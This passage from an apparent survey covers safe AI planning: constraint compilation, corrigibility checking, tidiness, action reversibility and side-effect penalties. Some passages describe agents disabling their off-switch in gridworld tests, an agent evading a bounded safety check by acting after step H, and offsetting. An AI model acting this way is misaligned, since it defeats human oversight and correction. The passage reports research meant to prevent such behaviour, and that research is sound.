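Many rules allow a much smaller translation, because most actions can't affect them. Suppose the designer writes the backup rule as 20 separate constraints. Deleting file 7 can break only the constraint on file 7, and goal regression shows that the action is safe exactly when file 7 is on tape. The compiler adds that fact to the action's precondition and leaves `archive` and `retrieve` unchanged. The whole rule adds 20 preconditions.

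An earlier compiler, TCORE, uses regression in this way, but it first writes out every action for every combination of objects. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers that skip that step. LiftedTCORE applies regression to general actions such as "delete *f*", where *f* can be any file. LCC doesn't use regression. It adds each "always" rule unchanged to every action's precondition, so it detects a violation one step late and then blocks the next action.

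The team tested the compilers on 280 problems from the seven domains of the latest International Planning Competition, with half an hour and 8 GB for each. They added several kinds of constraint and gave all the compiled problems to the same planner, LAMA. On the half of the problems whose constraints name particular objects, the compiled versions differed greatly in size:

| Compiler | Average number of actions | Average compilation time | Problems solved (of all 280) |
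|---|---|---|---|
| TCORE | 21,000 | 4.5 seconds | 245 |
| LiftedTCORE | 7 | 0.023 seconds | 238 |
| LCC | 8 | 0.003 seconds | 246 |

Making the description thousands of times smaller barely changed the number of problems solved, partly because LAMA writes out all the combinations itself before it searches. Planning was faster with LiftedTCORE than with LCC in 161 of the 234 problems that both solved, which is consistent with LiftedTCORE detecting violations before they happen rather than afterwards. On another set of problems with hundreds of constraints, TCORE did best because it changes only the few specific actions that can affect each constraint.

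These success rates of 85% or more are much higher than the 43 out of 573 that Steinmetz and colleagues recorded for rules in preconditions. The two teams used different problems, rules and compilers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Mantenoglou and colleagues didn't test plain pruning. Together, the results suggest that compilation works well when each rule is short and few actions affect it, and badly when one large formula is added to every action.

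### Rules about the order of events

Some rules relate different moments in a plan. *Linear temporal logic* expresses them with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An avoid condition is the simplest case, "always not φ". A designer might also require the agent to close a private file at some point after opening it, or to archive a file before deleting it.

The last rule doesn't replace the backup rule, because it lets the agent archive the file, erase the tape and then delete the file.

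*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) reports that planning with deterministic actions remains PSPACE-complete when temporal rules are added. The planner decides everything that happens later, so it can guess how the rest of the plan will meet the rule and then carry out that guess.

Guessing a plan no longer works when an action can have several outcomes, because an unlucky outcome may spoil the guess. Planning for an ordinary goal is then already EXPTIME-complete. A temporal rule can add computation time that is doubly exponential in the rule's length, and *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) reports that planning with linear temporal logic is complete for doubly exponential time. The planner has to track every way the rule might still be satisfied. A rule of length *m* can leave about 2ᵐ different sets of unfinished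 obligations, and the planner may have to distinguish 2 to the power 2ᵐ collections of these sets. That is about 4 billion collections for *m* = 5 and a number with 309 digits for *m* = 10.

Short rules usually stay far below this bound. The automaton for an avoid condition, for instance, has only two states, "no violation so far" and "violated".

A designer can avoid doubly exponential planning time by writing rules in *pure-past* linear temporal logic, which describes only what has happened up to now. These rules have a polynomial translation into standard planning. For example, the statement "the file has been on tape at some point" is true now if the file is on tape now or if the statement was already true one step ago, so one extra fluent can record it. A longer rule needs a similar record for each of its parts. Because the past doesn't change, the records stay correct whatever outcome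 an action has. Planning with uncertain actions is still EXPTIME, but the rule no longer makes it doubly exponential.

### Agents that are arbitrary programs

All these problems have a finite number of states, so an exhaustive search would eventually give an answer. That is not guaranteed when the agent can be any program with unlimited memory.

Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no checker can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will always remain corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. No program can do this in every case. For any program *P*, one can build an agent that runs *P*, does something forbidden if *P* stops, and otherwise does nothing. A checker that worked for every agent could therefore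 determine whether any program stops.

The theorem rules out a checker that works for all agents, but a particular agent might still be proved safe. Nayebi lists three ways to proceed: restrict the kinds of agent, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Weld and Etzioni's planner is an example of the first, because everything it can do is a sequence of described actions on a finite list of fluents. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept such a restriction in practice.

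Real computers also have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them. This helps very little, since even 1,000 bits of memory allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

The question becomes decidable again if the checker only has to determine whether the agent breaks the rule within the first *H* steps. If the agent and its environment are deterministic, simulating those steps once gives the answer. Nayebi makes the stronger claim that, for horizons of polynomial length, a randomised program can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero.

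The claim that checking a plan is easy seems too strong for agents that act at random. An agent could pick random values for the variables of a logical formula and disable its off-switch only if they satisfy every clause. The probability of a violation is then zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast checker would therefore also be a fast method for deciding satisfiability, which few complexity theorists expect to exist.

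Repeated simulation can support a weaker statement. If an agent breaks the rule in 1% of runs, then 300 independent runs have about a 95% chance of showing at least one violation. If it breaks the rule once in a million runs, a 95% chance requires about three million runs. The result covers only the first *H* steps, so an agent that waits until step *H* + 1 to disable its off-switch will pass.

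## Tidiness and the cost of undoing what a plan has changed

Suppose a user asks the softbot to find a message in some old mail files that are compressed, and the softbot can't search them without uncompressing them. Under the rule dont-disturb(compressed(*f*)), it would have to refuse, because uncompressing any file breaks the rule. The user probably doesn't mind if the softbot uncompresses the files, as long as it compresses them again at the end. Weld and Etzioni wrote this weaker requirement as restore(compressed(*f*)), and they called an agent *tidy* if it guarantees to respect all such constraints.

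### The definition

As before, *W*₀ is the initial state, *Wₙ* the state after the last action, and *Cθ* an instance of the condition *C*. A plan satisfies restore(*C*) with respect to a goal *G* when, for every instance *Cθ*:

if *Cθ* is true in *W*₀, then either *Cθ* is true in *Wₙ* or *G* implies that *Cθ* is false.

Dont-disturb applies to every state of the plan, whereas restore applies only to the last one, so the plan `uncompress`, `search`, `compress` satisfies restore. The user's goal also overrides restore when the two conflict. If the user orders the softbot to uncompress a particular file, the softbot may leave that file uncompressed.

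Restore constraints, like dont-disturb constraints, take the state of the world when the agent receives its order as their reference point, so the softbot doesn't have to compress files that were already uncompressed. They are also mutually consistent for the same reason as dont-disturb constraints.

Restore applies only to the final state, so it gives no protection if the agent is interrupted halfway. Each new order also resets the reference point. If the softbot fails to recompress a file, that file counts as originally uncompressed under the next order, and the softbot no longer has to tidy it.

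The exemption for goals is narrower than Weld and Etzioni intended. They wanted the order to prevail whenever carrying it out would necessarily leave a file uncompressed, but the formula exempts an instance only if the goal logically implies that it is false. In the disk problem with the constraint restore(`on-disk`), no plan can free the space and also put the file back, because `retrieve` uses up the space again. Since this conflict comes from the actions, and the goal `space` doesn't by itself imply that `on-disk` is false, every plan that reaches the goal violates the constraint as defined. The softbot would still carry out the order, because goals take priority over tidiness.

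### Reaching the goal first, then cleaning up

Weld and Etzioni proposed a planning algorithm with two phases. In the first, the planner looks for a safe plan that reaches the goal and ignores tidiness altogether. In the second, it goes through the actions of that plan and uses the `violation` function to test each effect against each restore constraint. When an effect may break a constraint, the planner does one of three things:

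- If the instance was false in the initial state, it does nothing.
- If the instance was true, it adds the instance to the plan's goals as a *cleanup goal*.
- If the effect applies to every object, as when one command uncompresses a whole folder, it adds a cleanup goal for each instance that was true at the start.

The planner then extends the plan to achieve the cleanup goals. If it runs out of ways to achieve one, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

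Cleaning up can make a new mess, so the planner runs the same test on every action it adds. Wiping a countertop, for example, may drop crumbs on a clean floor. The planner can add a step to sweep the floor afterwards or to catch the crumbs as they fall.

This algorithm can miss a tidy plan that exists. Weld and Etzioni described a goal that the planner can reach by either action *Ax*, which makes a mess that no other action can clean up, or action *Ay*, which makes no mess. Nothing in the first phase favors *Ay*, and if the planner picks *Ax*, the second phase fails. For instance, the softbot might be able to search an old mail file either by converting it to a new format or by reading it as it is. If nothing can convert the file back, the plan can be tidy only if the first phase chooses to read the file as it is.

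The planner could return to the first phase whenever the second fails, but Weld and Etzioni warned that it might then have to search through every way of reaching the goal. Suppose the softbot has 20 files to search and can convert or read each one. Its current plan is to convert the first file and read the others. A planner that revises its latest decisions first would try all 2¹⁹ combinations for the other files, more than half a million, before it reconsidered the first. If the first file can only be searched by converting it, the planner would end up with a plan no tidier than the original.

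Another option is to add all the cleanup goals to the main goal from the start. The task is then ordinary planning, and a complete planner will find the plan with *Ay*. However, it will find no plan if even one cleanup goal cannot be achieved. It would then have to decide which cleanup goals to drop, and 20 cleanup goals have about a million subsets.

### Why tidying is often cheap

Weld and Etzioni reported that the failure didn't arise in the cases they had investigated. The first of their two reasons is that most actions are reversible, partly because people design their surroundings that way, by writing commands that have inverses or installing dishwashers. They stated this as an observation and didn't count any actions.

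Weld and Etzioni offer the second reason as a conjecture. A set of goals is *serialisable* if the planner can achieve them one after another, in at least one order, without undoing any it has already achieved. It is *trivially serialisable* if this works in every order. The conjecture is that, for a partial-order planner, most cleanup goals are trivially serialisable with respect to each other once the planner has dealt with the main goal. After the mail search, for example, the softbot can compress the files in any order.

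If both premises hold and each mess is easy to reverse, the extra work is proportional to the number of cleanup goals. Weld and Etzioni equated that number with the length of the original plan. Searching 50 compressed files takes 100 actions, an `uncompress` and a `search` for each, and tidying adds 50 more. But the number of cleanup goals can far exceed the plan's length when one command affects many objects. For example, a single command that uncompresses a folder of 10,000 files creates 10,000 cleanup goals.

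*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, by Med, Chrpa and colleagues, provides some evidence on the first premise. It examined 1,859 actions that can have several outcomes, taken from one problem in each of 20 test domains. On average across the domains, 33% of actions were irreversible wherever they could run. A single fixed policy could undo another 35%, at least if the outcomes were favourable, and the method couldn't classify the remaining 32%. Pooling all the actions, which gives the largest domains the most weight, lowers the irreversible share to 9% and raises the unclassified share to 44%.

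Too many actions were unclassified for these figures to show whether most actions are reversible. An action also counts as irreversible if even one of its possible outcomes can't be undone, as with closing a window that may break. The differences between domains are more informative, since every action in three of them was irreversible. An agent's designer therefore has to check the particular domain, and even a large majority of reversible actions there doesn't help if the plan depends on an irreversible one.

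Reversible actions don't guarantee that tidying is possible, either. An agent can undo a plan made of reversible actions by undoing each step in reverse order, but this undoes the goal as well. In the 15-puzzle, where numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame with one empty space, every move is reversible. Suppose the goal is to swap tiles 1 and 2, and restore constraints require the other 13 to end where they started. Mathematicians have known since 1879 that no sequence of moves swaps two tiles and leaves the rest in place, so the agent can't reach the goal without leaving at least one other tile out of place.

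The conjecture about serialisability can fail when cleanup goals need the same scarce resource. Suppose a floor and a countertop both need cleaning. The last paper towel can clean either, and a sponge in the cupboard can clean only the floor. A planner that starts with the countertop uses the towel there and the sponge on the floor. If it starts with the floor, it may use the towel because it is closer, and then it has to reverse that decision before it can clean the countertop. Cleanup goals for files rarely conflict in this way, unless the disk is nearly full and compressing a file needs temporary space.

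### Deciding whether an action can be undone

If tidying fails because of irreversible actions, it would help to identify them before the agent takes them. Researchers have studied several versions of this problem.

In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) considered an agent that has run some actions and needs a further sequence to return it to the state it was in before them. By looking for one, the agent can determine which sequences it can undo. Their earlier paper, *On Reversing Actions* (2007), explained that the task differs from ordinary planning because the agent doesn't generally know which state it has to get back to. They found the problem intractable in general, so they proposed building a library of reverse plans in advance, from which an agent can look up a reversal quickly, in some cases in linear time.

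Weld and Etzioni's softbot has an easier task in this respect because it knows the initial state, so returning to it from the current state is an ordinary planning problem.

A designer who wants to label an action as safe needs a more general answer. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) defines an action as undoable if the agent can undo it whatever state it was in when it acted. The obvious check goes through every state in which the action can run, and there may be exponentially many. The paper instead translates the question into *contingent planning*, in which the planner starts with incomplete knowledge of the state and produces a plan that branches on what the agent observes.

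Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, introduced a notion of reversibility that covers the earlier ones. An action is *φ-reversible* if, for every state in which φ is true and the action can run, some sequence of actions leads from the resulting state back to the original one. It is *uniformly* φ-reversible if the same sequence works for all these states. It is *universally* reversible if it is φ-reversible for a φ that is true in every state.

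In the disk problem, `delete` is φ-reversible when φ is "the file is on tape and the disk has no free space", because `retrieve` restores the earlier state exactly. `delete` isn't universally reversible, because nothing can bring back a file that has no copy.

Deciding φ-reversibility is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. It is at least as hard as planning because we can turn any planning problem into a reversibility problem by adding a blank state and two actions. The action `begin` leads from the blank state to the problem's initial state, and `finish` leads from any goal state back to the blank state. An agent can then undo `begin` exactly when the original problem has a plan. Deciding reversibility is no harder than planning because a program can check the states one at a time, reusing the same memory.

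The two problems differ in complexity once plan length is limited. Finding a plan of polynomial length is NP-complete, but Morak and colleagues showed that checking for reverse plans of that length is harder. Planning requires only one short plan from one state, while an action counts as reversible only if there is a short way back to every state in which it could have run.

Later work extended the definitions to uncertain outcomes and to general actions such as "delete *f*". *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) proves the results for uncertain outcomes, and *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) proves those for general actions. These results involve two more classes, both of which contain EXPTIME. NEXPTIME contains the questions where a program can check a proof of every "yes" in exponential time, and EXPSPACE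 contains those that a program can answer using exponential memory.

| Property of the action | Exact requirement | Cost of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| φ-reversible | From each state satisfying φ where the action can run, there is a way back | PSPACE-complete |
| Uniformly φ-reversible | One sequence is the way back for all these states | At least PSPACE-hard |
| Universally uniformly reversible | One sequence is the way back for every state where the action can run | PSPACE-complete; NP-complete for sequences of polynomial length |
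| Weakly φ-reversible | The agent has a chance of undoing every possible outcome | PSPACE-complete |
| Strongly φ-reversible | The agent is sure to undo every possible outcome eventually | EXPTIME-complete |
| Strongly uniformly φ-reversible | One policy is sure to undo every outcome for all these states | EXPTIME-hard and in NEXPTIME |
| General action, known objects | Every version of the action is φ-reversible | EXPSPACE-complete |
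| General action, any objects | The same, whatever objects exist | Undecidable |

The last result arises because φ may be any sentence of first-order logic.

Universal uniform reversibility is often the easiest reversibility property to check for actions with one outcome, although it looks like the most demanding. Chrpa, Faber and Morak proved in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (2021) that the reverse plan can only involve variables that appear in the original action's precondition. A plan that set any other variable would always leave it with the same value, so it couldn't restore the different values the variable might have had before. A plan that required such a variable to have a particular value would fail in states where it had another. A planner can therefore ignore all other variables when it looks for a reverse plan. If the precondition mentions five true-or-false facts,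 the planner has at most 32 combinations to search, however large the whole problem is.

Their example is a truck that drives from A to B on a one-way road. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, the truck can always return by that route, whatever packages it carries. If a truck may only enter an empty location, the route works only when C is free. Driving from A to B is then uniformly reversible in the states where C is free, but no longer universally uniformly reversible.

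The general check, which uses contingent planning, takes more computation. Chrpa and colleagues note that contingent planning is EXPSPACE-hard in general, but Daum and colleagues found that existing contingent planners often performed well on competition problems and in an application for managing cloud computing systems.

Even a perfect test for reversibility would be a poor test for harm, because some harmless actions cannot be undone. In the disk problem, the softbot cannot undo its first backup of `paper.tex` because no action erases the tape. An agent that refused all irreversible actions could therefore never make a backup. Daum and colleagues allowed for such cases by also checking whether the agent can always get back to a state at least as good as the original. Restore constraints also require less than full reversal, since they cover only the conditions that the user has listed.

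### Restoring as much as possible

When the two-phase planner cannot achieve every cleanup goal, it drops each one it fails to achieve, so the result can depend on the order in which it tries them. Suppose the kitchen has no sponge, and the last paper towel can clean either the floor or both the countertop and the table. If the planner starts with the floor, it restores one surface instead of the two it would have restored by starting with the countertop.

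To restore as much as possible, the planner has to compare these outcomes. It can do so if each cleanup goal becomes a soft goal, with a penalty for leaving it unachieved, while the main goal stays compulsory. The best plan is then the one with the lowest total of action costs and penalties.

Keyder and Geffner (2009) showed in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that a planner that minimises action costs needs no special method for soft goals. Their compilation turns each penalty into the cost of an action. Consider the mail search with one file and two fluents, `compressed` and `found`. At the start only `compressed` is true. The compulsory goal is `found`, and `compressed` is a soft goal with a penalty of 5. The actions `uncompress`, `search` and `compress` cost 1 each, and the last two can run only when the file is uncompressed. The compilation has five steps:

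1. Add a fluent `working`, which is true at the start, and make it a precondition of the three original actions.
2. Add an action `end`, which costs nothing, makes `working` false and makes a new fluent `settling` true.
3. Add an action `collect`, which can run when `settling` and `compressed` are both true. It costs nothing and makes a new fluent `settled` true.
4. Add an action `forgo`, which can run when `settling` is true and `compressed` is false. It also makes `settled` true, but it costs 5.
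5. Replace the soft goal with the compulsory goal `settled`.

The planner now has two sensible plans. The tidy one is `uncompress`, `search`, `compress`, `end`, `collect`, which costs 3. The untidy one is `uncompress`, `search`, `end`, `forgo`, which costs 7. The planner chooses the lower-cost plan, so it compresses the file again. If `compress` cost 10, the tidy plan would cost 12, and the planner would leave the file uncompressed.

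The action `end` ensures that the planner can settle the soft goal only after it has finished changing the world. Without it, the planner could get credit for the soft goal by running `collect` at the start, while the file was still compressed, and then uncompress the file and leave it that way.

Each additional soft goal adds one fluent and two actions, so 1,000 cleanup goals add about 2,000 actions. The planner can settle soft goals in any order at the same cost, which creates many equivalent plans. A designer can remove these by fixing the order in advance. When Keyder and Geffner applied the compilation to problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition, ordinary cost-minimising planners did better on the compiled problems than specialised soft-goal planners did on the originals.

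The compilation also handles the choice between *Ax* and *Ay*, because the planner accounts for the mess while choosing how to reach the goal. If the penalty for an unrestored condition is larger than any difference in action costs, the lowest-cost plan uses *Ay*. If every action costs 1 and the problem has *n* fluents, a penalty of 2ⁿ for each cleanup goal makes the planner restore as many conditions as possible. Any reachable final state can be reached in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, so restoring one more condition always lowers the total cost. The penalty takes only *n* + 1 binary digits to write.

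These guarantees depend on finding an optimal plan. A satisficing planner may return any plan that meets the compulsory goals, including one that runs `forgo` for every cleanup goal and tidies nothing. Weld and Etzioni's two-phase planner avoids this without optimising, because it tries to achieve each cleanup goal before abandoning it.

Optimisation is also hard to avoid when a goal requires using something up. For example, making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, but not the whole carton. Weld and Etzioni suggested a `min-consume` constraint for such resources, and warned that the agent might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least. Soft goals can express the same requirement with one restore constraint, restore(intact(*egg*)), and a penalty for each broken egg. If the penalty is large enough, the optimal plan breaks only as many eggs as the omelette needs,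 though finding that plan is still PSPACE-complete in general.

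## Side effects that no rule lists

Dont-disturb and restore constraints protect only the conditions that someone thought to write down. If the pothole robot has rules only about tar and oil, it will keep both off the highway but may still leave the steamroller across a driveway.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect such gaps to become more common. In the past, people usually developed a planner's model and goals together, so the goals covered most of what the model could represent. A planner that learns its model from data may have a large vocabulary of fluents that its users never see. A user may not realise that a moving robot can break a vase, or may not know that the model has a fluent for broken vases. The user may also misjudge what a fluent such as `small` applies to, or expect the planner to use common sense. The problem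 can also lie in the model, which may have no fluent for the damage or may wrongly predict that the damage can't happen.

A planner that avoids side effects in general can make up for some of the user's oversights, because its model still represents changes that the user forgot to mention. It can't make up for errors in the model itself. It also needs a way to tell which changes matter, since almost every plan changes many facts, most of them harmlessly.

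### Changed facts, broken plans and blocked goals

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) proposed three scores for a finished plan in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. They assumed that the agent completes its task first and that the same agent or another one then pursues a further goal.

- **Changed fluents:** the number of fluents that differ between the first and last states, apart from changes that the goal asked for.
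- **Broken plans:** the designer lists goals that agents may pursue next, each with a policy for reaching it. The score is the number of policies that would have worked from the initial state but no longer work.
- **Blocked goals:** the designer lists only goals and the agents that may want them. The score is the number of goals that the agent in question could have reached at the start but can't reach now by any sequence of its own actions.

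The designer can give the listed goals different weights. If each weight is the probability that the next agent will want that goal, the plan with the lowest score is the most likely to leave the next agent's goal achievable.

In the disk problem, suppose the user will want `paper.tex` on disk and expects to find it there, so the user's plan has no steps. The user can also run `retrieve`. The two plans for freeing disk space then score as follows:

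| Score | `delete` | `archive`, `delete` |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fluents | 1 | 2 |
| Broken plans | 1 | 1 |
| Blocked goals | 1 | 0 |

A planner that minimises changed fluents will destroy the file without backing it up, because making a backup is one more change. Minimising broken plans doesn't distinguish between these options, since the file isn't where the user expects it in either case. Only a planner that minimises blocked goals will make the backup.

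In Klassen and colleagues' example, a robot truck crosses a grid to reach a factory. It leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil blocks all three goals. But the truck can clean up to three cells, and if it chooses the right ones, the tree and the fountain stay reachable, although the raccoon has to take a different path than it had planned. The beaver still can't reach the wood, so the truck's plan blocks one goal and breaks two of the animals' plans.

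### The cost of minimising each score

A program can count changed fluents by comparing two states, and broken plans by following each listed plan from the final state. To count blocked goals, it must decide for each goal whether any plan reaches it, a problem that is PSPACE-complete in general.

To find the plan with the lowest score, Klassen and colleagues adapted the soft-goal compilation to add a penalty for each listed item that isn't intact once the agent has reached its own goal. The items are fluents when the score counts changed fluents, and plans when it counts broken plans. For each listed plan, the compiler uses goal regression to work out what must be true for the last step to achieve the plan's goal, for the last two steps to achieve it, and so on. A ten-step plan gives 11 such conditions, including the goal itself, and the plan is intact if any of them is true.

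The compiler can't prepare conditions like these for a goal without a plan, so the planner has to look for a way to reach each goal:

1. When the agent has reached its own goal, an action called `clone` copies the value of every fluent.
2. For each goal on the list, a `reset` action restores the copied state and gives the turn to the agent that may want that goal.
3. The planner either finds actions by which that agent reaches the goal, or pays the penalty.

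A compiled plan therefore contains a further plan for every goal that can still be achieved. With 50 goals, the planner must solve up to 50 more planning problems, whose solutions depend on how the agent reached its own goal. Copying the fluents also doubles their number, which squares the number of possible states.

The team tested the compilations on 12 problems: the wildlife example and 11 adapted from competition domains about air travel, floor painting and storage. The lists were short, with two to four goals or three to eight plans. The table gives planning times in seconds for four of the problems.

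| Problem | Ordinary planning | Fewest changed fluents | Fewest broken plans | Fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 0.5 | 20.2 | 6.5 | 38.0 |
| floortile-a | 0.5 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 56.4 |
| storage-c | 0.4 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| storage-c3 | 0.4 | 163.5 | 159.3 | 53.7 |

With compilation time included, avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning on every problem. In the wildlife problem, it reduced the number of blocked goals from three to one. Minimising changed fluents reduced the number of changes from 17 to 13 but left all three goals blocked.

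On floortile-a, minimising changed fluents cut the number of changes from 6 to 2 but raised the number of blocked goals from 0 to 1. Robots in this domain can't stand on a painted tile, as Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues explain in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, so the positions of the paint and the robots probably matter more than the number of changed fluents.

The problem storage-c3 adds two irrelevant duplicates of every object to storage-c. Ordinary planning took no longer, but compilation went from 0.9 seconds to about 50, and minimising changed fluents took 23 times as long. Much of this extra time comes from the implementation, which, like TCORE, writes out every action for every combination of objects.

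These times can't be used to rank the three scores by difficulty because the team used a different planner for most of the blocked-goal problems. That may be why the blocked-goal score was the quickest to minimise on storage-c3. Minimising changed fluents took longer than minimising broken plans on 9 of the 12 problems, presumably because a problem has many more fluents to settle than listed plans.

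A designer who counts blocked goals still needs a list, but of what other agents might want instead of what might go wrong. Klassen and colleagues wrote their lists by hand, and they warn that a robot that protects the listed goals may do more damage to unlisted ones. They also score each future goal separately. If a robot uses all but one of the eggs and two roommates each want an egg, the score is zero because each goal is still reachable on its own, even though only one roommate can have the egg.

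### Relative reachability

A designer can do without a list of goals by treating every state as a possible goal. Researchers developed this idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. At each step they subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

task reward − β × *d*(*s*; *s′*)

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* measures the difference and β sets the penalty's weight.

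The simplest measure is whether the agent can still get back to *s′*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, objected that this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all states:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

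|*S*| is the number of states. *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent is already in state *x* and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, it is the expected value of γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps on the best route and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, *R* is the probability that the agent can ever reach *x*.

The disk problem has four reachable states. With γ = 1 and the initial state as the baseline, `delete` makes three of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. The plan `archive`, `delete` makes two unreachable, for a lower but still heavy penalty of 0.5. Those two are the initial state, in which no copy is on tape, and the state in which the file is gone for good, so part of the penalty is for making that loss impossible.

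The measure also penalizes each further piece of damage less. Suppose a room has many vases, and the agent can break any of them but mend none. Breaking the first vase rules out half of all states, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second rules out half of the remainder and adds 0.25. The eleventh adds only 1/2048, and the total penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. An agent whose task already requires it to break several things therefore has little reason to spare the next. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to states that people value, which would require someone to supply the weights or the agent to learn them.

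The exact calculation covers every pair of states, and 20 fluents produce about a million states and 1.1 trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that this is intractable for anything more complex than gridworlds, which are small test environments made of square cells. They proposed using a set of representative states instead. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions another approach alongside relative reachability, in which a program learns which changes are irreversible from the order of its observations. If a vase is always intact in earlier observations and broken in later ones, the damage is probably irreversible.

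### Choosing the baseline

In classical planning, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so comparing the world with its initial state is a reasonable way to measure side effects. In a changing world, the same comparison can make an agent prevent changes that it isn't causing. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty and the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt.

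An agent can instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this inaction baseline can cause another problem, called *offsetting*. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. With discounted relative reachability, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Without discounting (γ = 1), it left the vase off the belt, because taking it off is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

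A third option, the *stepwise inaction* baseline, compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized only once for each change and can't gain anything by undoing the rescue. To detect delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after being dropped from a tall building, the agent simulates what would happen if it did nothing further, both with and without the latest action.

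This baseline can still miss damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the broken vase. At the next step, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to a baseline of inaction from the start, although none of their 2020 experiments tests for offsetting.

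Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline, either. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car would earn no penalty. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but the designer would then have to define a suitable default for every kind of task.

### Attainable utility preservation

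Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of all states with a small set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent pays for changing how much reward it could earn under each of them. Its reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the reward for the task, λ is the penalty's weight, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the discounted reward that the agent could expect under auxiliary function *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued only *i*.

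Random functions can work because one event often affects many of them. Breaking a machine, for example, makes it harder to earn any reward that depends on it. Five random functions were enough in one gridworld where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner. With five functions, an exact table for 20 fluents would hold about five million values for each action, instead of a trillion reachability values. This table still doubles in size with each additional fluent.

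Turner and colleagues chose a formula that penalises gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If people are about to shut the agent down, disabling the switch leaves it with more options than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't deter it. The drawback is that the formula also penalises useful improvements.

In five gridworld tests, an agent with this penalty and a perfect model of its environment avoided every side effect. An agent using relative reachability failed two of the tests, disabling the off-switch in one and putting a rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attributed the difference to their baseline and their penalty on gains, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used both. The results therefore show that auxiliary rewards take less computation than reachability, but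 not that they are a better measure.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states, where patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward. A neural network compressed images of the game into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. A second network learned to predict how much of this reward the agent could collect.

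On all four tasks, the agent trained with a penalty caused fewer side effects than one trained without it. It caused 28% as many on the easiest building task and 39% as many on one with randomly appearing cells, and it earned more reward on both. On a harder building task it caused 63% as many but earned less reward. On the removal task it caused three quarters as many and earned about the same reward.

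An agent with a simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects on two tasks where little changed unless the agent acted. On the task where cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

Each training run took 8 hours on a graphics processor with the penalty and 6 hours without it. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, which surprised the researchers. They tested the agents in the environments used for training, so the main comparison doesn't show how well the behaviour carries over to new ones.

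### Future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues started from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. It rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

auxiliary reward = β × *D*(*s*) × Σᵢ *F*(*i*) × *V*ᵢ(*s*)

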